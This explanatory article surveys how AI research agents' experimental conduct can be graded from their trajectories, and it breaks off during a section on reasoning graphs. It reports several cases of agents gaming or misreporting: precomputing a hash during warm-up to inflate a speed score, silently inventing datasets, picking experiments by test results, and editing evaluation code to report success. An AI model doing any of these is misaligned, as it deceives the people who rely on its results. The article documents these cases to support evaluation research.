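# Grading how AI agents conduct experiments instead of what they find

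## What an agent's research record contains and what graders look for

A research agent is a large language model that carries out part of a scientific project and chooses its own next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the work. Machine learning suits such agents well because an experiment is a program and its result is a number in a log file. An agent can write the training code, run it, read the numbers and write up a conclusion without human help.

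Someone then has to decide whether to believe the conclusion. They can give the final result an outcome score, for example by running the submitted model on test data the agent never saw. They can also use the record of the run to grade the agent's experimental conduct, meaning how it chose, ran, compared and interpreted its experiments, regardless of what they showed. This grade is called a process score.

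### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, turns that text into actions. It gives the model access to files, a command line and other tools, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the output. This lets the agent work in a loop in which it proposes a change, runs an experiment, reads the result, decides what to do next, and starts again.

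The best-known example is an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described in March 2026, which he had set to improve the training of a small language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the agent edits a training script, trains the model for a short fixed time (say, five minutes) and reads the validation loss, a measure of prediction error on data kept out of training. It keeps the change if the loss fell and otherwise restores the previous script. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%.

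*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a slower version, in which one agent spent about ten weeks redesigning an image-recognition network through roughly a hundred experiments. On each pass, the agent read its research log, proposed a single change with a written motivation, edited the code, and made a log entry before starting the run. After the run, the agent added the result and a short interpretation. It committed the change to version control if the new design beat the best one so far, and reverted it otherwise. Because the agent changed one thing at a time, it could tie each result to one cause.

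Safdar and Saadeldin found that their agent preferred small, safe changes, and they trace most of that preference to the keep-or-revert rule, which rewards whatever helps immediately. So a grader who marks an agent down for timid experiments may partly be penalizing it for following its instructions.

### What the trajectory holds and what it lacks

The full record of a run, called its trajectory, consists of messages, tool calls, code, logs, data files and reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a "transcript" or "trace". How much of it is saved depends on how the logging was designed. The logging system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) saves the agent's standing instructions, the complete text the model received before each call, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory or files. A grader can use such a log to check what information the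 agent had when it made a decision.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a record built more for science. It includes:

- plans that the agent commits before the experiments that use them;
- a timeline of events, with every human input;
- each claim, with its evidence and a mark showing whether it is exploratory;
- the request, response and cost of each call to a model;
- a digital fingerprint of every file, and a single command that regenerates the reported numbers.

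The plans are very useful to a grader because a dated plan makes it possible to tell a prediction from an explanation the agent thought of afterwards.

Most published systems offer much less. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents an open-source research assistant, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent run should record.

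Failed runs are the easiest part of the record to lose. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), where coding agents build medical models, the instructions tell the agent to reset the code after a worse result and delete that run's saved models. The results table stays outside version control, so anyone who later reads just the version history will find only successes. Other designs avoid this with little extra work. Safdar and Saadeldin removed rejected changes from the code but kept them in the log, and *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses a history that the agent can only add to, so accepted, discarded and crashed attempts all stay visible. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) keeps the files of every failed trial because a system can appear to improve simply by losing its difficult runs.

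Agent logs show which papers an agent retrieved and what code it executed, but *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that they usually omit the steps from evidence to conclusion. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent working in a planning style that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating how the results had changed its beliefs. The agent may have changed course for good reasons, but nobody could trace which evidence led it to do so.

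An agent can write its own record, or separate software can write it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, a study from the Chinese company Meituan, had to instruct their agents to save their work after each iteration and keep a journal. Such a journal is useful, but it is the agent's own account of itself. In *K-Dense BYOK*, separate software adds a line to a log for every action. A command that runs an analysis script does not show which files the script will affect, so the software compares the folder before and after the command runs and labels any cases that remain uncertain.

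### Why there is often no answer key

The goal of Karpathy's loop was a lower loss in a fixed time, so the metric directly measured success. Many research questions have no such metric. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists for 15 follow-up projects that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. About half are exploratory, such as finding where a simulation method breaks down or how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question, and there is no reference answer to check its conclusion against.

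In that situation a finding can look correct and rest on very little. It may be luck, since two runs of the same training code rarely end at exactly the same loss. It may be leakage, where information from the test data gets into training and inflates the score. Or it may be selection, where the agent tries many things and reports the best. Selection is stronger than it sounds. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes and none of them does anything. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of the 700 will still beat the average by about three standard deviations of ordinary run-to-run noise. (Karpathy's improvements carried over to a larger model, which is decent evidence that they were not all of this kind.)

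In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such faults in two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which take a project from idea to finished paper. They invented a classification task so that neither system could have encountered it before. Neither system peeked at the test data, but both sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the one provided, without saying so in the paper. Both also had access to the test results when selecting which experiments to report, and favored those with strong test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. These faults were hard to spot from the finished papers but considerably easier with the logs and code.

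In a hypothetical run, an agent reports that a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training) lowers a small language model's validation loss from 3.300 to 3.290. It trained the model once with the new optimizer and once with the standard one, the baseline, using one seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights). It tried several learning rates for the new optimizer and kept the best, but ran the baseline at default settings.

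The outcome score here, 3.290, measures the saved model, but the agent's claim was about the optimizer. Anyone could load the model, measure it again and get the same figure. That figure would be the same if the new optimizer were better, if the seed were lucky, or if tuning accounted for the whole improvement and the standard optimizer would have reached 3.290 with as much tuning. Chance could easily produce the gap if repeated runs of the baseline vary by about 0.01, but is an unlikely explanation if they vary by 0.001, and one run of each optimizer can't show how much they vary. Fresh test data would help guard against leakage but would not settle the other questions, because a model that owes its low loss to a lucky seed may well do better on new data too.

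Sometimes the score is also an inaccurate measure of the model's work. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to speed up the calculation of a standard digital fingerprint. It computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster.

### Five elements of conduct

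Graders who look past the score mostly look for five things.

- A control is a comparison run that differs from the tested run only in the factor under study. For the invented run, that means the same network, data and training length, with only the optimizer changed.
- An ablation removes one component of a method to see whether the gain depends on it. If the new optimizer came with its own schedule for the learning rate, the agent could run it once with the old schedule.
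- Baseline fairness means giving the older method comparable tuning, data and compute. The invented run fails here.
- Repeating an experiment over several seeds shows how much of a result is chance. The invented run fails here too.
- Hypothesis revision means changing a stated belief because of evidence the run produced. If three more seeds wiped out the gap, the agent should withdraw its claim about the optimizer.

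The first four leave traces in settings files and training logs, so a careful reader can often check them without trusting anything the agent wrote. Checking hypothesis revision depends much more on the agent's own words. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) labels the steps of a trace as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgment to show which steps followed from which, though there is little to label if the agent never states a hypothesis.

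A grader would mark the agent down for the invented run whether or not the optimizer works. Ignoring the result is both the appeal of grading conduct and the obvious objection to it.

### Where the standards come from

Machine learning researchers developed these standards for their own work, before research agents existed, after finding that they often could not reproduce one another's results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that a statistical test would have led a reader to conclude that they came from different methods (p = 0.0016).

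Baseline results also varied widely. Three public implementations of one algorithm, run with the same settings on that same robot, finished with average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher could make a new method look better by comparing it with the third. Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to report every setting, to tune baselines until they at least match their published performance, and to run many seeds with proper significance tests.

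NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, put some of this into a checklist that everyone submitting a paper to its 2019 meeting had to complete. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist, which asked for the range of settings tried, how the best were picked, the exact number of runs, and error bars. These questions were well justified, because earlier studies had found that new methods often stopped beating old ones after a more thorough search of the settings.

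The checklist had modest results. Authors answered that error bars did not apply for 36% of papers, though only 9% of submissions were mainly theory. About a third of reviewers (34%) found the answers useful in judging a paper, and Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of the work. The checklist also relied on self-reporting and had no item for ablations or changes of hypothesis. A good trajectory gives a grader a record of the runs left out of the paper, which reviewers in 2019 rarely had.

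### Four views and four disputes

Evaluators disagree about how to use an agent's research record. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* argues that graders should score the process itself. Anthropic advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Li and colleagues do score the process, but they apply fixed rules to logged signals instead of having a model or person judge it. Lee and colleagues require honest conduct and treat any submission that fails this requirement as untrustworthy, whatever result it reports. The choice between these views depends largely on four disputed points: whether graders can assess conduct accurately, whether good process scores correlate with sound conclusions, how much the grading costs, and whether the scores remain meaningful once developers train agents to raise them.

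## How each element of conduct can be scored from the record

To score conduct, a grader has to decide what to look for in the files for each of the five elements. Software can do some of this work, such as counting seeds, comparing settings files and checking dates. Other parts need judgment, such as whether the agent picked a reasonable baseline. An agent can pass most of these checks without doing good research, sometimes by accident.

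The hypothetical optimizer run is a convenient test case. It has a gap of 0.010 in validation loss, one seed per optimizer and an untuned baseline.

### Seeds

The evidence is a log of every run, with its seed and final score. Software can count the seeds on each side of the comparison and recalculate the averages. If somebody has measured how much repeated runs vary, it can also check whether the difference between the averages is large compared with that variation.

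Suppose runs that differ only in their seed have losses with a standard deviation of 0.008 with either optimizer. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 0.008 × √2, or about 0.0113. The gap of 0.010 is only 0.9 standard errors. If the two optimizers were equally good, the new one would still have a lower loss by at least that much about one time in five.

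With eight seeds each, the standard error falls to 0.008 × √(2/8), or 0.004. A gap of 0.010 is then 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large in the new optimizer's favor only about once in 160 tries. This assumes the gap stays at 0.010 as seeds are added. If the agent reported the first comparison because it looked good, the average gap over new seeds will probably be smaller.

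The grader still has to judge whether the seed covers all the randomness that matters. In many programs the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, but the split between training and validation data stays fixed, so the result may depend on that one split. An agent can also run twenty seeds and report only the best eight. A log written by separate software would show this, but the agent's own summary might not.

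### The credibility layer

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, put checks of this kind around a research agent that develops steering programs for spacecraft. The agent adjusts settings such as network width and learning rate on two simulated problems. One is a rendezvous with a target, and the other is docking with a target while staying out of a forbidden zone. The checks, which they call a "credibility layer", work as follows:

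1. They train a fixed baseline configuration with K different seeds (ten for each problem) and calculate the mean and standard deviation of its score. That standard deviation becomes the unit of noise.
2. The agent searches, using one seed per configuration. Software labels each result as better than the best so far, worse, or within the noise.
3. When the search ends, they retrain the top few configurations on fresh seeds and report the average instead of the best single score.
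4. They accept the winner only if its average beats the baseline's by at least two noise units and it meets any safety rule on every seed.

On the rendezvous problem, the baseline missed the target by 4.04 meters on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The agent's configuration missed by 0.101 meters, an improvement of about 15 noise units. On the docking problem, the improvement was 5.2 noise units.

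The fresh seeds changed the winner both times. In docking, an agent that trusted its best single run would have picked a network 128 units wide, which scored 0.33 (lower is better). Over ten new seeds, that network averaged 0.61 and its results varied a lot, while one 256 units wide averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

The two-unit threshold is very strict about small gains because it is measured in standard deviations instead of standard errors. The invented optimizer's gap of 0.010 is 1.25 standard deviations, so it fails however many seeds the agent runs. With ten seeds on each side and equal variation, two standard deviations equal about 4.5 standard errors. Chance results will rarely pass, but many real improvements will also fail, which is a problem for an agent that makes progress in small steps.

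The threshold is also easy to pass when the baseline is weak. Jain and Linares tried 60 random configurations on the rendezvous problem, and the best one missed by 0.635 meters in a single run. They did not put it through the checks, but it was about 13 noise units better than the baseline. Passing therefore shows that an improvement over the baseline was not luck, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent searched.

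The layer discards any retraining run whose training loss is more than twice the original run's, to remove runs that were short of computing resources. This rule could also remove runs that failed because the method is unstable, so a grader should check how many runs the layer discarded and why.

### Repeating the implementation

A new seed reruns the same program, but an agent's claim is often about an idea, which can be implemented in many ways. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the implementation matters. They wrote short specifications of ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as filtering out unhelpful features, and fixed what every version had to do. Language models then wrote many separate programs for each idea, for a total of 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks that involve classifying rows of a table.

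In the main follow-up, on 18 tasks, the accuracy of programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. But across the whole study, 69% to 83% of programs scored exactly the same on all three of their seeds. Someone who only reran the same program with different seeds would usually have seen no variation and concluded that the result was reliable.

Ning and colleagues then imitated a research agent. They picked the idea with the best average score over five programs, kept its best program, and tested that program on separate data. They also tested twelve newly written programs for each idea. They did this once with a model limited to four calls per program and once with one that could edit files more freely.

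| Gain over the baseline, in accuracy points | Limited model | Freer model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same ideas | 0.10 | 0.35 |

So more than half of the apparent gain came from the particular program rather than the idea. But that average depends heavily on a few tasks. On the median task, the difference between the selected program and the new ones was only 0.03 points for the limited model and 0.02 for the freer one. Among programs that a model judged faithful to the idea, removing a single task cut the freer model's average difference from 0.33 to 0.01. The study's four main tests, on whether different ways of combining several programs' scores led to better choices of idea, found no clear effect. The study is good evidence that implementations vary, but weaker evidence that this variation often misleads an agent.

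The balance between the two kinds of variation may also differ in other programs. Most of these programs used decision trees, whereas neural networks usually vary more from seed to seed.

Ning and colleagues use a standard formula to divide a budget between seeds and new implementations. The best number of seeds per implementation is

(seed variation ÷ implementation variation) × √(cost of an implementation ÷ cost of a seed),

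where variation means standard deviation. If the two kinds of variation are equal and a new implementation costs four times as much as a training run, each implementation should get two seeds. If training costs more than writing the code, as it often does for large neural networks, one seed each is enough and the rest of the budget should go on new implementations.

Repeating the invented run with eight seeds would therefore support reusing that agent's code. To support the broader claim that the optimizer is better, someone should also reimplement it from its description.

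### Ablations

Software can find ablation runs by comparing settings files. A person or a model has to judge whether the agent removed the component it credits for the gain, because an agent can fill a table with ablations of parts that nobody thought were important.

Jain and Linares automate the process with what they call leave-one-out pruning. After accepting a configuration, they take each setting the agent changed, return it to its default while keeping the others, and retrain. If the score gets worse by at least one noise unit, they keep the change. Otherwise they train again with a second seed, average the two results, and drop the change if it made less than half a unit of difference. If the score improved without the change, they drop it and flag a possible interaction with other settings.

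On the rendezvous problem, five of nine changes mattered by this test, including the number of training examples and the width of the network. The other four, such as the batch size, seemed to have no effect. But when Jain and Linares removed all four together, the error rose from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so they kept all four. Testing one component at a time can miss this kind of effect, because two components may do the same job, and removing only one of them may then change little.

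A simpler explanation may be that the noise unit is too large. It is 0.26 meters because it comes from the baseline, whose results varied much more than those of the final configuration (0.007 meters). Half a unit is 0.13 meters, which is more than the final configuration's entire error, so removing a change could double the error and the test would still label that change unnecessary. Some of the four changes may well have mattered on their own, and a grader would need the noise of the final configuration to find out.

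The noise estimate also has to be good. On the docking problem, the learning rate appeared to matter until Jain and Linares measured the noise with ten seeds.

### Controls

To check a control, a grader compares the code and settings behind two runs. If the agent saved a version before each run, software can list every line that differs. This is especially easy in Jain and Linares's system, where the data and scoring code stay the same and the agent can change only the values in a marked block of the training script. Software rejects any other edit and logs every proposed change, including those that failed.

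Even when the list of differences is short, more than one factor may have changed. Doubling the batch size, for example, halves the number of updates the model gets from the same data. In a loop like Karpathy's, where every run lasts five minutes, a change that speeds up the code also gives the model more training steps. In the invented run, the new optimizer might have a different default for weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small. The loss would then reflect both changes, even though the code comparison would show only one changed line. Someone who understands the training code has to spot these hidden changes.

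Some differences between runs don't appear in the code. A software library may have changed, or the agent may compare its new result with a baseline score from weeks earlier, before it made a dozen other edits. Even the same seed can produce different starting weights if the new code draws an extra random number before it creates the network. The safest control is a fresh baseline run with the current code, which a grader can check for by comparing the dates of the two runs.

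Comparing code can also make an experiment that changed one setting look like it changed several, because the agent may have reformatted a file or renamed variables at the same time. A record of the settings the program used is therefore better evidence than the code.

### Baseline fairness

The most direct evidence of fairness is the number of tuning trials on each side of the comparison. Software can count them if the log includes failed and abandoned runs, and it can also add up the computing time.

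The number of tries matters because picking the best result favors the side with more tries, even in a short search. Ning and colleagues use a standard result for scores that follow a bell curve. The best of several equally good options is expected to score above their average by about 1.16 standard deviations with five tries, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty.

Suppose the agent in the invented run tried five learning rates for the new optimizer and they were all equally good. With a standard deviation of 0.008, the lowest of the five losses would be about 0.009 below their average. The standard optimizer had only one try, so picking the lowest loss could by itself explain nearly all of the 0.010 gap. Rerunning the chosen learning rate on fresh seeds would remove the part of the advantage that came from luck but not the real benefit of tuning, so the agent also has to tune the standard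 optimizer.

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods run a similar number of trials. Jain and Linares compared their agent with random search, which chooses settings at random and ignores earlier results. On the rendezvous problem, the agent ran 57 experiments and random search ran 60. The agent's error was less than a sixth of random search's, but its winning configuration trained for longer than any that random search tried. Jain and Linares call the comparison suggestive for that reason.

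On the docking problem, the agent ran 23 experiments and random search ran 24. The agent kept a safety filter on throughout. Random search turned the filter off in more than half of its experiments, and the spacecraft entered the forbidden zone in every one of those. That left fewer than 12 random search experiments that could have met the safety rule.

A grader should compare the ranges of settings as well as the number of trials. The grader can check whether the baseline's best value is at the edge of its range, since a better value may then lie outside it. This also helps catch an agent that inflates the number of trials by trying absurd learning rates for the baseline.

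Tuning that happened before the run is the hardest part to judge. The default settings of a popular optimizer may reflect years of other people's experiments, none of which appear in the agent's log. One untuned run with those defaults could be a fairer baseline than the count suggests, or a much worse one if the defaults were developed on a different kind of model.

### Hypothesis revision

To score how an agent responds to a result, the grader needs a hypothesis dated before the run, the result, and a later statement that connects the two. In Jain and Linares's system, the agent must state a hypothesis, the mechanism it expects, and a numerical result that would count as failure before each experiment. Software can compare the outcome with that number. The agent's next few proposals show whether it then drops the idea.

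*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* presents a stricter system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Each hypothesis gets its own entry in a log that the agent can add to but not edit. The entry holds a testable prediction and the probability the agent gives to the hypothesis being true. Three rules then apply:

- The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. For computed results, it must also certify that the test was adequate and the result valid, or the probability stays where it was.
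- It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less.
- If it cannot test a hypothesis any further, it must shelve it and give a reason.

In one materials science task, the agent gave an explanation based on electron structure a probability of 0.50, and its tests lowered that to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18, and turned to other explanations. A reader can see from the log which test caused each change.

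The study compared the agent with the protocol to the planning agent that never stated how its beliefs had changed, running each three times on the same language model. The planning agent always went from a hypothesis to a test, and it went from a test to evidence 61% of the time. After evidence, it moved straight to another hypothesis or test. The agent with the protocol followed evidence with a belief update 78% of the time.

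The comparison is a little lopsided because one agent had a tool for recording beliefs and instructions to use it, while the planning agent had neither. The result shows only that the planning agent did not write down its beliefs unprompted.

Software can enforce the protocol's rules, but it cannot check whether the probabilities are sensible, because the agent makes them up and certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis in the log that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up refuted, which may be a sign of trouble. According to the study, the agent may have been right to be confident, or it may have tested the hypotheses it favored too leniently. The record also depends on how well the agent uses the tool. In one run, an older model proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of them.

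A grader can sometimes use Bayes' rule to check the size of a belief change. Suppose the agent in the invented run began with a probability of 0.5 that the new optimizer was better. The most favorable assumption for its claim is that the true improvement equals the 0.010 it observed. Even then, the one-seed result is only about 1.5 times as likely as it would be if the optimizers were equal, which raises the probability to about 0.6. The same gap over eight seeds each would be about 23 times as likely, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.96. An agent that jumped from 0.5 to 0.9 after one seed would be overconfident, even if it filled in every field correctly.

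### Two rubrics for experimental design

Many graders combine these elements in a rubric, a written list of criteria, and give it to a language model judge. Two rubrics from 2026 take quite different approaches.

*ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates an agent's experimental design with a single "design soundness" score from 1 to 10, which covers the baselines, metrics, ablations and internal logic together. A score of 7 or 8 means a mostly sound design with a minor gap, such as one missing baseline, and 3 or 4 means significant gaps or logical flaws. Two language models each score every task three times, and their scores are averaged.

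A single number is easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a 6 could mean weak baselines or missing ablations. The rubric also scores the completeness of the design separately, so an agent that omits ablations can lose points twice.

More seriously, an agent can get a good design score without running anything. AI Scientist-v2, an open-source research agent, scored 6.39 for design soundness across 35 tasks, ahead of three of the other five systems. It scored only 1.28 on a separate measure of whether the results came from real experiments. Judges had to give a 1 or 2 on that measure if they found no data files and no sign of a run in the logs, so the low score might partly reflect poor record-keeping. Still, ranking by design score alone would put AI Scientist-v2 above systems with far better evidence that they had done the work.

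In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the parts of an experimental design separately. For each of 300 published machine learning papers, they showed a model the problem and the method but not the experiments, and asked it to plan the experiments. A judge then compared the plan with the paper's own experiments and gave six scores from 0 to 5. Three scores cover the plan's structure (main experiments, ablations and further analyses), and three cover its specific choices of datasets, baselines and metrics.

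When scoring structure, the judge treats names as placeholders. A plan that tests on the wrong dataset loses points under datasets but not under main experiments, so each mistake counts once. Some mistakes, such as inventing a dataset or using a metric that does not suit the task, reduce the relevant score to zero.

Scoring structure and specific choices separately showed that models did better on structure, by an average of 2.78 points out of 15. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 4.62 for its further analyses but 2.01 for its datasets. Part of this difference may come from the scoring method, because a sensible dataset can still lose points if the original researchers used another one.

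Liu and colleagues compared the judge with a human expert on 60 plans. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.73 and 0.80. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. They revised the rubric until the judge matched the expert, so agreement on new plans could be lower.

The rubric grades only plans, not runs. It also requires a published paper for comparison, which open-ended research doesn't have. Its structural half would be easier to adapt, since a grader can check whether a plan isolates each component without knowing the right answer.

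Neither rubric has a separate score for seeds or tuning effort, where the invented run has its two worst faults. A judge using He and colleagues' scale could justify any score from 3 to 6. Under Liu and colleagues' rubric, the agent would probably score well on baselines, because the standard optimizer is the right comparison even though the agent never tuned it.

### A score sheet for the invented run

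A sheet with one row per element avoids that problem. The one below scores each element 0 if it is missing or failed, 1 if partly done and 2 if properly done. It follows Liu and colleagues in counting each fault only once.

Suppose also that the agent tried five learning rates for the new optimizer, which comes with its own schedule for changing the learning rate during training. Before the run, the agent predicted that the new optimizer would win, and afterward it wrote that the result confirmed this. Because the claim is about the optimizer and its schedule together, the comparison is still controlled even though both changed.

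| Element | What the record shows | Score | What would earn a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | One per optimizer; the gap is 0.9 standard errors | 0 | Eight fresh seeds for each optimizer |
| Ablations | No run of the new optimizer with the old schedule | 0 | That run, over the same eight seeds |
| Controls | Same network, data and training length; only the optimizer and its schedule differ | 2 | Already earned |
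| Baseline fairness | Five learning rates for the new optimizer, one for the standard one | 0 | Five learning rates for each, over similar ranges |
| Hypothesis revision | A dated prediction, then a claim of confirmation that the evidence does not justify | 1 | A conclusion that matches the evidence, and a stated result that would overturn it |

The total is 3 out of 10, but the rows are more useful because they show what the agent should do next. It would need four more runs to tune the standard optimizer, then eight seeds each for the new optimizer, the tuned standard optimizer, and the new optimizer with the old schedule. That makes 28 extra training runs, compared with the six used for the original claim.

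## The case for grading the process

The invented optimizer run would score 3 out of 10 for conduct even if the new optimizer really is better. Supporters of process grading think the low score is right, because bad experiments can't justify a conclusion, even a true one, and a lucky success is no reason to trust the agent on its next problem.

### The argument from justification

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, makes this argument most fully. They start from the old philosophical idea that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer has a good justification for it. In science, the justification comes from how the researcher reached the conclusion. If an agent gets the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence and leaving its hypotheses untested, they write, its "reliability on new problems is unknown".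 Kevin Jablonka, one of the team, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that scientists usually can't trust a result unless they also trust the process behind it.

Benchmarks that check only answers give the same mark to an agent that looked the answer up and an agent that worked it out by testing hypotheses. They also score a wrong answer from a careful investigation the same as a made-up one.

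In the optimizer example, suppose half of all proposed optimizers lower the loss by 0.010, the other half change nothing, and runs vary by 0.008 as before. An agent that trains once with each optimizer and announces an improvement whenever the new loss is lower will be right in about 62% of its announcements. An agent that uses eight seeds for each optimizer and announces an improvement only when the average gap is above 0.005 will be right in about 89%. If both agents announce the same true improvement, an outcome score rates them equally, but the second agent's next announcement deserves much more trust.

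With enough announcements, outcome scores would separate them too, but only if someone knew the right answer each time, which nobody does in open-ended research. Peer review, replication and the risk to their reputations also discourage human scientists from careless work. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that agents face none of these pressures, so evaluators have to measure the agents' reasoning directly.

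### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) describes a lucky success. Eulig asked coding agents to distinguish muons from electrons by the light they produce in a simulated detector buried in ice. Three of the five agents that got no hints measured the fraction of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each flash. This worked well for particles passing 10 meters from the detector, where the average fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce a compact burst, so more of their light arrives early.

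That explanation was wrong. At 10 meters, the detector picks up about eight times as many photons from an electron as from a muon, and with so many photons, a few will arrive very late. These late photons stretch out the flash, so its first quarter lasts longer and includes most of the light. When Eulig measured the share of photons that arrived within a nanosecond of the first one, it was higher for muons (0.37) than for electrons (0.17). At 25 meters, where both particles produce only about four photons, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both.

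More data from 10 meters would have kept confirming the agents' result. Eulig accepts that checking outcomes is enough when a system will be used under the same conditions it was tested in. But scientific claims usually extend to new conditions, and an agent with the wrong explanation can't predict where its claim will fail.

Eulig found this pattern, which he calls "correct answer, wrong mechanism", in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models. The study used one simulation, and one person judged every run, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

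Eulig also proposes a check that takes little work. A grader uses the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions the agent did not rely on, then runs the simulation under those conditions. This caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required a second check that uses an already known, better measure, which a grader of new research would not have. Eulig designed both checks after finding the cases, so they may do worse on new ones.

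Lucky successes also occur in software engineering. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, scored 1,136 runs in which coding agents fixed a real software problem and passed the tests. They classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. But the label covers several different things:

- Of the 122 lucky passes, 41 were incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were too weak. These were lucky in the ordinary sense.
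- Another 42 reached a working fix through repeated trial and error. This wastes time, but the fix may be perfectly good.
- In 15 cases, the agent had found a valid solution that differed from the usual ones. The scoring method compares each run with other successful runs, so an original approach can lose points.

*ClawTrack* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before stumbling on the answer. The agent got a perfect task score and a process score of 0.38. The argument from justification gives little reason to mark that agent down, because a slow search can still end in a well-supported answer. Graders who want to find unjustified conclusions should score wasted effort separately.

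An agent can also succeed because it came across the answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested this by giving agents access to a source with the correct answer in one condition and the same kind of source with a wrong answer in another. In one set of tests, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct answer, so the agents were using what they found. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists more extreme cases, including agents that edited the evaluation code to report success.

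### A study of 25,000 runs

Ríos-García and colleagues wanted to know how often agents reason badly. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, which fall into three groups:

- In the workflow domains, there is a known route to the answer and the agent has to carry it out. The tasks are simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, operating an atomic force microscope, and training a machine learning model to predict properties of materials.
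- In the planning domain, the agent designs a way to make a target molecule within a budget.
- In the inquiry domains, the agent has to work out something hidden. It identifies a molecule from its spectra, finds which ions are in a solution, or infers the wiring of a circuit from resistance measurements.

They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two harnesses, which they call "scaffolds". One harness, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning along with its actions. The other uses the model's built-in tool-calling format.

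Agents did well on workflow tasks with detailed guidance, and the best combinations had near-perfect scores in two of the domains. But even the best combination scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the spectra and ion tasks.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's reasoning ability from separate quiz questions and included it in a statistical model of success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the harness for 1.5%. They conclude that better harnesses alone will not fix the agents' reasoning. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two simple harnesses, and they acknowledge not testing more elaborate ones.

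### From transcript to graph

To study the reasoning itself, the team turned 626 trajectories into graphs in three steps. They used only ReAct runs, because those contain written reasoning.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trajectory in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labeled the steps. A step could be a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment (an interpretation of a result) or a commitment to an answer. The model had to support each label with a quote.
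2. In a second pass, it drew arrows between related steps. An arrow can run from a hypothesis to its test, from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a judgment. Arrows can also mark a contradiction, or an update from an old hypothesis to a new one. (The study lists "update" as a sixth type of step, but the labeling instructions record it as an arrow.)
3. The team defined good and bad patterns of reasoning as shapes in the graph and counted how many trajectories contained each one.

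One of the graphs comes from a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule. It had a hypothesis that the molecule was a certain isopropyl ester, and it tested this by simulating the ester's spectrum. The central part of the graph looks like this:

test (simulate the spectrum) → evidence (the simulated signal comes from six hydrogen atoms) → judgment (the real signal comes from three, so this is the wrong molecule) → contradicts → hypothesis (the isopropyl ester)

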